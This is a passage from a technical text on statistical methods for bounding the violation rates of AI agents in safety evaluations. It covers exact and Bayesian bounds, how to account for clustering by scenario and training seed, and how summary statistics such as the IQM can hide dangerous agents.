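The same reasoning extends to tests with violations. The evaluator rules out every rate at which k violations or fewer would have had a probability below α. The upper bound U is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes contain a violation. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For k = 0 the sum has one term and the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = α. Statistical software solves the general case as a quantile of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1: U is the 1 − α quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

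At 95% confidence and for small rates, the bound is roughly 3/n with no violations, 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. A developer who wants to support a 1% limit therefore needs 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. The evaluator has to choose one of these plans before the test, because adding episodes after each violation until the bound falls to 1% would give an unsafe agent several chances to pass.

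The Clopper–Pearson bound has at least the stated coverage for every true rate and every number of episodes. Its actual coverage is usually higher because k is a whole number, so the bound moves in steps. Two alternatives give tighter bounds but do not guarantee the stated coverage.

The Wilson interval still uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). With no observed violations, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), so the interval does not shrink to the single point zero.

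A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before the test. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the distribution after k violations in n episodes is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Given the prior, the true rate lies below the 95% quantile of this distribution with 95% probability. Under the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible, a clean test of n episodes gives the bound 1 − α^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact method's bound for n + 1 clean episodes.

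| Method (100 episodes) | 95% upper bound, no violations | 95% upper bound, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 2.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 3.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Wilson | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.9% | 3.8% |

The bounds in the table are one-sided. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another standard choice meant to be neutral, but it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With no violations, it gives a bound a third lower than the uniform prior does. The prior matters this much because a clean test can rule out only high rates. It can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, so the probability given to each depends on the prior. A developer confident enough to choose Beta(1, 1000) would get a bound of 0.27% after 100 clean episodes, mostly because of the 1,000 imaginary clean episodes in the prior. Readers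 of a safety claim that relies on a Bayesian bound need to see the prior and the result under a neutral alternative.

To separate the test's evidence from the prior, Kaur calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between two specific harm rates. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3, so someone who thought the higher rate likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

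Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide, and Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples. Both judge an interval by its coverage and its width. This suits estimates of a model's accuracy, where errors in either direction do similar harm, but for a safety limit, guaranteed coverage matters more than a narrow interval. Under the one-sided Wilson bound, 268 clean episodes are enough to claim a violation rate of at most 1%. However, an agent with a true rate of 1% completes 268 clean episodes 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% the claim allows. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound requires 31 more clean episodes, which keeps this probability below 5%.

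The lower end of the interval is less useful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero if a model gives no harmful answers in the sample. Such a result is consistent with a perfectly safe agent but cannot confirm that the agent is perfectly safe.

### What counts as a failure

These bounds apply to any yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator has to choose one that captures what matters. Like the collapsed training runs that showed no hacking, a navigation agent that tips over in the first second looks safe, because the episode ends before it can enter a hazard.

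GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, deal with this in a procedure for customers who receive a trained policy from a vendor and cannot inspect it. They count an episode as a failure if the agent does not achieve the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget d:

failure = (goal not achieved) or (total cost > d)

They then calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and accept the agent only if the bound is at or below a limit. In their experiments the limit was 5%, the cost budget was 100 per episode, and each agent ran for 10,000 episodes.

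In one of GS and colleagues' tasks, an agent steers a simulated car to goals among hazards. One agent, trained with a penalty for cost, exceeded the cost budget in 3.7% of episodes, with an upper bound of 4.2%, so it would have passed a test of safety alone. But it failed at the task in 10.1% of episodes, which brought its combined failure rate to 13.7%, and it failed the combined test by a wide margin. Another agent, trained without the penalty, never failed at the task but exceeded the budget in 19.5% of episodes. Each agent was trained with a single seed, so these results describe the individual agents and are only weak evidence about the algorithms.

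The combined definition prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing, but it also hides why episodes failed. A failure rate of 4% could consist entirely of harmless timeouts or entirely of collisions. Readers can tell these cases apart if the evaluator reports both components alongside the total, as GS and colleagues do.

### Agents close to the limit

GS and colleagues also calculated how many episodes their 5% limit requires at 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 episodes are enough. One failure raises the number to 77, two to 105 and three to 132. With ten failures the agent needs 306 episodes, and with 100 it needs 2,275, an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

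More episodes are needed as the agent's violation rate gets closer to the limit. The upper bound exceeds the observed rate p by roughly z√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of episodes and z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. To pass, the agent needs this margin to be smaller than the gap between its rate and the limit, so halving the gap takes about four times as many episodes.

Suppose a test must show with 95% confidence that an agent's violation rate is below 1%, and the developer wants at least an 80% chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.1%, 473 episodes are enough, with at most one violation allowed. At a true rate of 0.5%, the developer needs about 1,940 episodes and can allow 12 violations. The requirement rises to about 14,000 episodes at 0.8% and 59,000 at 0.9%. All four rates are below the limit, but a rate of 0.9% requires over 100 times as many episodes as a rate of 0.1%.

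Even agents that meet the limit often fail the shortest plan, which requires 299 episodes with no violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. A developer who expects an occasional violation should therefore plan a longer test that allows some.

An agent can also fail a test because the test was too short. In the car task, GS and colleagues' best agent failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, and its upper bound was 5.10%, above the 5% limit. They had set a stricter confidence level for each result because they also tested the agent under eight kinds of noise and wanted all nine bounds to hold at once. The test did not establish whether the agent's true failure rate was above or below the limit. At the same observed rate, roughly 16,000 episodes would have brought the bound below 5%.

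### Graded costs and the zero-variance trap

Some safety measures are amounts, such as the total cost of an episode or the force of a collision. If each cost lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average cost c̄ of n independent episodes falls far below the true mean μ:

P( c̄ ≤ μ − ε ) ≤ exp( −2nε² / (b − a)² )

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − α:

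μ ≤ c̄ + (b − a) · √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

The bound assumes only the range of the cost distribution, not its shape. Its margin is wide because it allows for the most variable distribution within that range, in which half the episodes cost a and the other half cost b. GS and colleagues measured a mean cost of 28.88 over 10,000 episodes and obtained an upper bound of 43.88, a margin of 15 that corresponds to a possible range of 1,000 per episode. For reward, where they assumed a wider range, the same agent had a mean of 23.35 and a lower bound of −276.64, which is useless for deciding whether to accept the agent.

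Hoeffding's inequality also applies to violations, with a = 0 and b = 1, but it is a poor choice because it requires 14,979 clean episodes for a 1% limit, while the exact bound requires 299. If the safety question is whether an episode's cost exceeds a particular threshold, the evaluator can count the episodes whose cost exceeds it and use the exact bound.

Bounds that use the observed variance are much tighter when most costs are similar, which makes them attractive for safe agents, but the sample may miss a rare, large cost. Suppose an agent's cost is 1,000 in 0.5% of episodes and zero in the others, so that its true mean cost is 5. In 100 episodes there is a 61% chance that every cost is zero. The observed variance is then also zero, and a normal interval based on it puts the mean at exactly zero, even though the evaluator has seen no example of the large cost. The Wald interval fails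 in the same way.

A valid variance-based bound, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, includes a term that depends on the range and the number of episodes but not on the variance, so the bound stays above zero even when the sample variance is zero. After 299 episodes with no cost, and with a possible cost of up to 1,000 per episode, the empirical Bernstein bound limits the mean to about 29, while Hoeffding's bound gives 71. The evaluator can get a tighter bound by combining the range with the exact bound for rates. At 95% confidence, at most 1% of episodes have any cost, and no episode's cost can exceed 1,000, so the mean is at most 10.

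Learning algorithms can also treat cost and reward differently. The algorithm in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) works out which actions may be safe using cost bounds that ignore the observed variance. It uses observed variances only when it plans for reward.

### Saving physical trials

Tight bounds are especially useful in robotics, where every episode takes a person's time and wears out hardware. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers commonly evaluate robot policies on fewer than 50 physical episodes. It calculates lower bounds on the success rate of policies that learn from human demonstrations, which is equivalent to calculating upper bounds on their failure rate.

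Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes removes the excess coverage of the Clopper–Pearson bound. This makes the count continuous, so the bound can have a coverage of exactly 95%, and no other 95% lower bound has a smaller average shortfall below the true success rate. Always setting the random number to zero gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. A laboratory can also calculate the average shortfall in the worst case, and so find the fewest episodes that achieve its chosen confidence level and tolerable shortfall.

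Vincent and colleagues calculated 100 such bounds for each of five simulated manipulation tasks, using 40 episodes per bound. For each task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 held, close to the intended 95. They then tested a real robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, the arm succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes, which gave a lower bound of 64.1%. With another red object in view, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, which gave a lower bound of 3.5%. Fifty episodes were enough to show that the arm met a 60% requirement in the first setting.

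The randomised bound is a problem for safety claims because it depends on a random number, so two evaluators with identical data can report different bounds. After 50 episodes without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%. The randomised bound is 4.5% if the random number is 0.5, and zero if it exceeds 0.95, which happens one time in twenty. The 95% coverage is correct on average over many tests, but a developer could redraw the number until the bound was low enough. An evaluator making a safety claim with this method should therefore fix the random number before the first episode, or accept the slightly higher Clopper–Pearson bound.

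## Dividing a test budget among runs, scenarios and episodes

Suppose a laboratory trains five navigation agents with the same method and tests each of them 50 times on each of 20 maps, for a total of 5,000 episodes. If it used the exact bounds for independent episodes, it would be counting every episode as new evidence. But all five agents may fail on a map where the goal lies behind a row of hazards, and the 250 episodes on that map would then mostly repeat one finding. The 1,000 episodes from each agent are also partly redundant, because they come from a single training run. With clustering by both scenario and training run, the laboratory has evidence from only 20 maps and five runs, and running more episodes with the same agents on the same maps does not increase either number.

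### One agent on several scenarios

A test of one fixed agent is the simplest case, because differences between training runs play no part. Each scenario has its own violation rate, which is the share of episodes that would contain a violation if the agent repeated that scenario indefinitely. Let τ² be the variance of these rates across the population of scenarios, and let w be the variance of a single episode's outcome within a scenario, averaged over scenarios. If the evaluator draws C scenarios at random and runs E episodes on each, the formula of Milletarì and Kundu gives the variance of the observed mean rate:

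Var = τ²/C + w/(CE)

The observed rate on one scenario varies around the population mean because scenarios differ in difficulty, which adds τ² to the variance, and because of chance in the scenario's E episodes, which adds w/E. Averaging over C independent scenarios divides both terms by C. Running more episodes on the same scenarios reduces only the w/(CE) term, so the variance never falls below τ²/C.

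Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, treating all 400 attempts as independent gave an estimated standard error of 0.025, while the two-level formula gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. Increasing the number of attempts to 100 per task would reduce the pooled estimate to about 0.011, but the true standard error would only fall from 0.068 to 0.065.

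The intraclass correlation, ρ = τ²/(τ² + w), expresses the same problem as a share of variance. It is zero if all scenarios have the same violation rate and one if each scenario always ends the same way. The CE episodes carry as much information as

CE / (1 + (E − 1)ρ)

independent episodes. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for different language models. At 0.59, even an unlimited number of repeats would reduce the standard error by only 23% compared with a single attempt per task. At 0.95, the reduction would be under 3%.

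The correlation between episodes of the same scenario, ρ, is usually smaller for rare violations, because chance within a scenario makes up most of the variance. If an agent's violation rate averages 5% and has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between scenarios, ρ is only about 0.05. Even then, with 50 episodes per scenario, the variance of the estimated rate is 3.6 times what it would be if all the episodes were independent, so 1,000 episodes on 20 scenarios give about the same precision as 280 independent episodes.

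If new scenarios are free, as with a map generator, the best design for a given number of episodes is one episode per scenario. Scenarios for the account agent cost more, because someone has to write a customer, a set of records and a rule for what counts as a violation. If a new scenario costs as much as k episodes, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

E = √(k · w/τ²)

In the example, w/τ² is 18, so if a scenario itself uses as much of the budget as 20 episodes, the best number of episodes per scenario, E, is about 19. The budget for 20 scenarios with 50 episodes each would cover 36 scenarios with 19 episodes each. This change would reduce the standard error only modestly, from 1.30 to 1.16 points, so the exact choice of E matters little when scenarios use this much of the budget.

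### Clean tests and related scenarios

Clustering can increase uncertainty far more when the test finds no violations. Suppose the agent completes 50 episodes on each of 20 maps without a violation. If all 1,000 episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.3%. If the map alone determined whether a violation occurred, the test would amount to 20 observations, and the bound would be 13.9%.

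The bound of 13.9% is valid however strong the clustering is. On a map with violation rate p, all E episodes are clean with probability (1 − p)ᴱ, which is at most 1 − p. A randomly drawn map therefore stays clean with probability at most 1 − μ, where μ is the mean rate over the population, and C independent maps all stay clean with probability at most (1 − μ)ᶜ. The evaluator can therefore use the exact bound with the number of maps in place of the number of episodes. Using the number of episodes would require knowing that the maps have similar violation rates, and a clean test provides no evidence about that. One clean episode on each of 1,000 random maps supports the 0.3% bound without that assumption.

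Scenarios can be variants of one another. For *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built 1,249 safety test items from 157 recorded episodes of agents using tools, about eight per recording, by changing one risk factor at a time. In one item, a user asks for a computer to be shut down at midnight, and in a variant, that computer is running an intensive-care monitor. An agent that misunderstands the original request may fail several of its variants for the same reason.

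Shang and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling the 157 recordings, keeping all the variants of each recording together. Their main result was that all 20 models acted unsafely more often when the scenario offered no safe way to fulfil the request, and every interval for the difference excluded zero even under this stricter analysis. The differences were large, with the strongest models acting unsafely 27–40% of the time without a safe option and 5–7% of the time with one. If the difference had been only two or three points, the interval might have included zero.

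When nobody has recorded which prompts are related, an evaluator can try to infer the families. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and include the groups in a statistical model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. But prompts with similar wording may not fail in similar ways, so known families are a better basis for grouping when the evaluator has them.

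### Several agents on the same scenarios

For a claim about a training method, the laboratory also needs several agents. In a crossed design, every agent faces every scenario. With S training runs, C scenarios and E episodes for each pair of agent and scenario, the variance of the mean violation rate is

Var = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(scenario)/C + σ²(interaction)/(SC) + σ²(episode)/(SCE)

The seed variance measures how much agents' average violation rates differ between training runs, and only more training runs reduce its contribution. The scenario variance measures how much harder some scenarios are than others for all agents, and only more scenarios reduce its contribution.

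The interaction variance is the variance left after accounting for each agent's average and each scenario's average. For example, an agent may be safe in general but take one kind of unsafe shortcut. More runs or more scenarios reduce its contribution. This variance can be large in safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five language models on four safety benchmarks, running each model inside four different programs, and attributed 59% of the random variance to the interaction between model and benchmark. The interaction between scenarios and runs of a single method may be smaller, because the paper compared different models.

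The episode variance is the chance variation that remains when the same agent repeats the same scenario. Any extra episode reduces its contribution, whether the scenario is old or new. The formula assumes that repeats are independent, which may not be true for agents that depend on shared servers or live services. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent attempts would, especially for agents. If a slow server affects a whole afternoon of tests, that afternoon's episodes form another cluster, and the evaluator should spread the episodes over several days.

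Suppose the method's mean violation rate is 5%, with standard deviations of 2 points between seeds, 5 between scenarios and 3 for the interaction. An episode scores either 0 or 100 points, so the total variance of a single outcome is 5 × 95 = 475 squared points. Seeds, scenarios and their interaction account for 4 + 25 + 9 = 38 of these, which leaves 437 for the episodes. For five agents, 20 scenarios and 50 episodes per pair, the variance of the mean is

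4/5 + 25/20 + 9/100 + 437/5,000 = 0.80 + 1.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 2.23

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 1.49 points. The naive formula, which treats the episodes as independent, gives a variance of 475/5,000 = 0.095 and a standard error of 0.31 points. The 5,000 episodes give about as much precision as 213 independent ones.

| Agents | Scenarios | Episodes per pair | Total episodes | Naive standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) |
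|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 20 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.10 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 250 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same agents and scenarios barely reduces the actual standard error, although the naive one falls by two thirds. Using 20 agents and 250 scenarios cuts the actual standard error by more than half without adding an episode, but it requires 15 more training runs. Even for small agents, that takes far more computation than extra testing. In the first experiment of *Memory or a Clock?*, each agent trained for 200,000 steps, and a test episode lasted at most 32. Each training run therefore used at least as many steps as 6,250 test episodes, and 15 runs would use at least as many as 93,750 episodes.

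The laboratory should start by replacing repeated episodes with new scenarios, which is cheaper than training more agents. With five agents and 1,000 scenarios, the standard error falls to 0.96 points. Adding more scenarios can't bring it below 0.89, because the seed variance alone contributes 0.80 to the variance of the estimate. A laboratory has to pay for more training runs only if it needs more precision than this.

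### Fixed test sets and wider populations

All these standard errors refer to new agents from the method on new scenarios from the population. A narrower claim leaves out some of the terms. For the design with five agents, 20 scenarios and 50 episodes per pair, the standard errors in points are:

| Claim about | These 20 scenarios | The population of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| These five agents | 0.30 | 1.19 |
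| The training method | 0.99 | 1.49 |

The naive figure of 0.31 is therefore about right only for these five agents on these 20 scenarios.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, also known as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes a language model's benchmark accuracy, measured on the fixed test, from its generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. NIST reports that this is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions.

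Keller and colleagues also analyse tests with generalized linear mixed models. In a typical mixed model, the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) equal a term for the language model's ability plus a term for the question's difficulty. The mixed model treats the difficulties as random draws, usually from a normal distribution, and estimates their spread from the data. Keller and colleagues applied the approach to simulated data and to 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the mixed model's assumptions fitted the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy resembled the simple averages but had narrower intervals.

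The extra precision comes from the assumptions, and assuming that difficulties are normally distributed is risky in safety tests. An account agent might behave almost perfectly in 95% of conversations and nearly always break a rule in the other 5%, where a customer asks for an unusual kind of refund. A normal distribution describes that split poorly. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, but a test with few violations provides little data for doing so.

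Mixed models also show where the variance comes from. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two question sets, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical statements are valid. On the tables, the models were more consistent across repeats of the same question but varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help less on the tables than on the logic problems.

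An agent's success on a fixed test set may not carry over to even slightly different situations. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a strong language model that had completed computer tasks, then replayed them with a small script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On a benchmark with varied data, appearance and starting screens, the script succeeded only 6.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the model. More repeats on OSWorld would have measured the script's success rate there more precisely, but would not have shown how it would do elsewhere.

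The wider population also has limits. D'Oro and colleagues deliberately chose the 15 mobile applications in their benchmark, so they treat the applications as fixed and resample only the levels below them. Their intervals cover new tasks in those applications but not new applications. Similarly, a claim about the account agent might cover new customers at one company but not other companies.

### Measuring the sources of variance first

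To choose a design, the evaluator needs rough values for the four variances, which a small pilot study can supply. *Memory or a Clock?* is a good example, although it measured success rather than safety. An agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a small grid world where it could see only the cells in front of it. The experiment compared a network with memory to a smaller one without, using 30 seeds for each. It tested all 60 agents on the same 64 maps, then replayed every map three more times with the weights frozen.

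For the network without memory, the estimated standard deviations were about 6 points between seeds, 30 between maps and 14 for the interaction of seed and map. The best way to improve precision depended on the measure. For the gap between the two networks' final success rates, chance in the test episodes explained only 25% of the variation between seeds, so running three test rounds instead of one reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

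The results were very different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. An agent passed if it succeeded on at least about 75% of the validation maps at two consecutive checkpoints. Chance in the episodes explained 76% of the variation in this verdict, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed required 93 seeds with one test round and 46 with three.

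Many safety tests end in a pass or fail verdict. Suppose an agent passes if it commits at most two violations in 100 episodes. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% would pass about 68% of the time, and two independent tests of it would give different verdicts 44% of the time. Comparing methods by the share of their agents that pass would take many more training runs than comparing their violation rates, unless each agent gets a much longer test.

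For claims about new maps, differences among the 64 maps alone gave a margin of error of about 7 points either way for the network without memory. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take at least 140 maps, even with unlimited seeds.

The pilot calculations use mean squares, which measure the variation between seeds (MS_S), between scenarios (MS_C), in their interaction (MS_SC) and between repeats (MS_E). In the notation of the crossed design, the estimates are

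- σ²(episode) = MS_E
- σ²(interaction) = (MS_SC − MS_E)/E
- σ²(seed) = (MS_S − MS_SC)/(CE)
- σ²(scenario) = (MS_C − MS_SC)/(SE)

The pilot needs at least two episodes per pair of agent and scenario, because one episode is not enough to distinguish the interaction between agent and scenario from chance. The main test can then use one episode per pair.

A pilot with few agents estimates the seed variance only roughly. Even if the agents' rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation with five agents runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. In the worked example, if the true standard deviation were 4 points instead of 2, the standard error for 20 agents and 250 scenarios would rise from 0.6 to about 1 point.

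### Intervals when clusters are few

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of individual episodes. For a claim about a method, it draws agents with replacement and keeps all of each one's episodes. This preserves the dependence within each agent's results, but the interval can reflect only the agents in the sample. For the five agents with violation rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 18%, the 95% cluster bootstrap interval is 2.6% to 12.0%. The formula for a mean, which accounts for having only five runs, gives an upper limit of about 14%.

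*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated texts grouped by author, which resemble episodes grouped by scenario. Formula-based intervals were accurate only when they used both the effective number of texts and the right number of degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of clusters (here, authors). A 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way with five clusters and 2.09 with 20, instead of the usual 1.96.

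The hierarchical bootstrap draws clusters with replacement, as the cluster bootstrap does, but then also draws episodes with replacement within each chosen cluster. Anglin, who clustered texts by author, found it more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each author had written a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when each had written only a few. Differences between clusters already include some chance variation from within them, and resampling the episodes adds it again, which matters most in small clusters. Resampling only individual episodes is much worse. In D'Oro and colleagues' simulations, intervals that ignored the correlation between related tasks could miss the true value more than half the time.

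Neither method fully handles a crossed design, in which every agent faces the same scenarios. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own analysis, which resamples 53 groups of results and then the cases within each group, even though the groups share cases. To account for variation among both agents and scenarios, the evaluator can resample each separately and keep every episode of each drawn agent on each drawn scenario, although with only five agents the result still depends on which five were tested.

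A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the levels together. It assumes that the clusters' rates come from a common distribution and pulls the estimate for a cluster with few episodes towards the overall mean, which is called partial pooling. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared this approach with naive intervals, a bootstrap over single items and a cluster bootstrap on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The two methods that ignored the clusters gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning effort affected the agents' results were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

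A strong prior can make an estimate stable even when the estimate is wrong. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the software framework that the ICML paper recommends, uses priors described as mildly informative. In one example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. At 0.2, a shift of one standard deviation would raise a violation rate from 5% to about 6%. That example had more than 1,000 answers in each of two domains, enough for the data to outweigh the prior. With five scenarios and a handful of violations, the same prior would lead the model to treat the scenarios as nearly alike.

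The prior matters most when there are no violations. After 50 clean episodes on each of 20 maps, both kinds of bootstrap return an interval from 0 to 0. A hierarchical model gives an upper bound, but the bound depends heavily on the prior because the data cannot show how much the maps differ. A prior that treats the maps as nearly alike can give a bound close to the 0.3% for 1,000 independent episodes, while one that allows a few maps to be very dangerous can give a bound many times higher. If the difference affects the decision, the developer can test the agent on new maps or use the 13.9% bound, which needs no prior.

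## Summary numbers and what they hide

Most reports reduce the results from several agents and scenarios to one or two numbers. Even when the test is well designed, this can hide the most important finding. Suppose a laboratory trains ten agents with one method. Nine never violate the safety condition, and the tenth violates it in 30% of its episodes. The mean violation rate is 3%. The median is 0, and so is the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning adopted the IQM because it excludes extreme scores, but here the agent with the extreme score is the one the developer most needs to know about.

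### The Atari 100k study

A study of the Atari 100k benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues has strongly influenced current practice in deep reinforcement learning. An agent in this benchmark learns each of 26 old video games from only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most researchers trained their algorithm three or five times on each game. They rescaled the scores so that a random agent would get 0 and an average human 1, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages.

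Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average over 100 test episodes. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs, as if each sample were a new study, and calculated the median for each. The medians varied widely, and some published values lay far above or below what the algorithm would achieve on average. Precise medians took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. The study used the equivalent of 2,400 to 3,600 days on one graphics processor, which few research groups could afford for a single comparison.

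The medians were also biased. Suppose three games have true average scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the true median is 0.3. A run on the middle game scores 0 or 0.6 with equal probability, while runs on the other two games always score their game's average. With one run per game, the median is either 0.2 or 0.6, and its average over many studies is 0.4. More runs per game shrink this bias, because the middle game's average settles near 0.3. For SPR, one of the five algorithms, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, over a third of SPR's average lead over a competing algorithm.

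Several published conclusions changed. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published medians ranked them in the opposite order. The paper introducing CURL, another algorithm, had reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far above CURL's published result. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten.

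### Tools for a handful of runs

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a set of tools for studies limited to three to ten runs per task. One of these, the stratified bootstrap, resamples runs separately within each task. With 26 games and five runs per game, it draws five runs with replacement for each game, calculates the summary from the resulting 130 scores, and repeats this 50,000 times. Because the games stay the same in every resample, the resulting confidence interval accounts for variation between training runs on these 26 games, but not for variation between games. On a larger Atari benchmark, resampling the games as well made the intervals much wider.

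Using all the tasks together makes the bootstrap more reliable. For the mean score on a single game, coverage was often below 95% even with 30 runs. For summaries over all 26 games, about ten runs were enough, but three gave intervals that were too narrow. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Position* that bootstrap intervals became reliable only with 10 to 100 runs per task, depending on how they weighted the tasks. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks about 334,000 times each. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time and used the mean instead of the IQM, which may explain part of the difference.

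To calculate the IQM, the evaluator combines the scores from all runs and tasks, sorts them, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest, so one task with enormous scores can't dominate the result. The IQM also has much narrower confidence intervals than the median, because it uses half the scores, while the median depends on only one or two of the task averages.

A performance profile shows all the scores as a curve. For M tasks with N runs each, its height at threshold τ is the share of runs that score above τ:

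F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (M · N)

The curve falls from left to right and crosses a height of one half at the median of the combined scores. If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals their mean.

The probability of improvement is the chance that algorithm X beats algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. For each task, the evaluator compares every run of X with every run of Y, counts a win for X as 1 and a tie as ½, and averages over all pairs. The evaluator then averages these scores across tasks. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating the one it was supposed to improve on.

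The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

gap = average of max(γ − x, 0)

A score x above the target has a gap of zero, so an excellent result on one task can't compensate for a failure on another.

These tools have since spread to other areas of reinforcement learning. *CIG* (2026), a paper on how agents explore, reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals over five seeds and calls this "the community accepted way" to obtain significant results. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the IQM, performance profiles and the probability of improvement to compare controllers for radio networks. In safety research, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added six seeds to its original three and reports the IQM over all nine. However, Jordan and colleagues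 noted in 2024 that few researchers had adopted the more rigorous and demanding practices earlier critics had recommended, such as training many more agents.

### The same tools on safety data

With ten agents on one task, the IQM typically drops the two lowest and two highest scores. A method that produces two dangerous agents in ten can therefore have the same IQM as one that produces none. The stratified bootstrap doesn't fix this. For the ten agents above, it gives a 95% interval of 0 to 5% for the IQM, because a resample has a positive IQM only if it contains the dangerous agent at least three times. The interval correctly shows that the IQM is uncertain, but it doesn't reveal that one agent has a violation rate of 30%.

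The dropped scores may reflect a consistent failure rather than chance. Suppose all ten agents avoid violations on seven tasks but violate the safety condition in every episode of an eighth. The eighth task supplies 12.5% of the scores, so the IQM drops all of them and is again 0. The mean violation rate is 12.5%, and any customer who uses one of these agents for the eighth task will see a violation every time.

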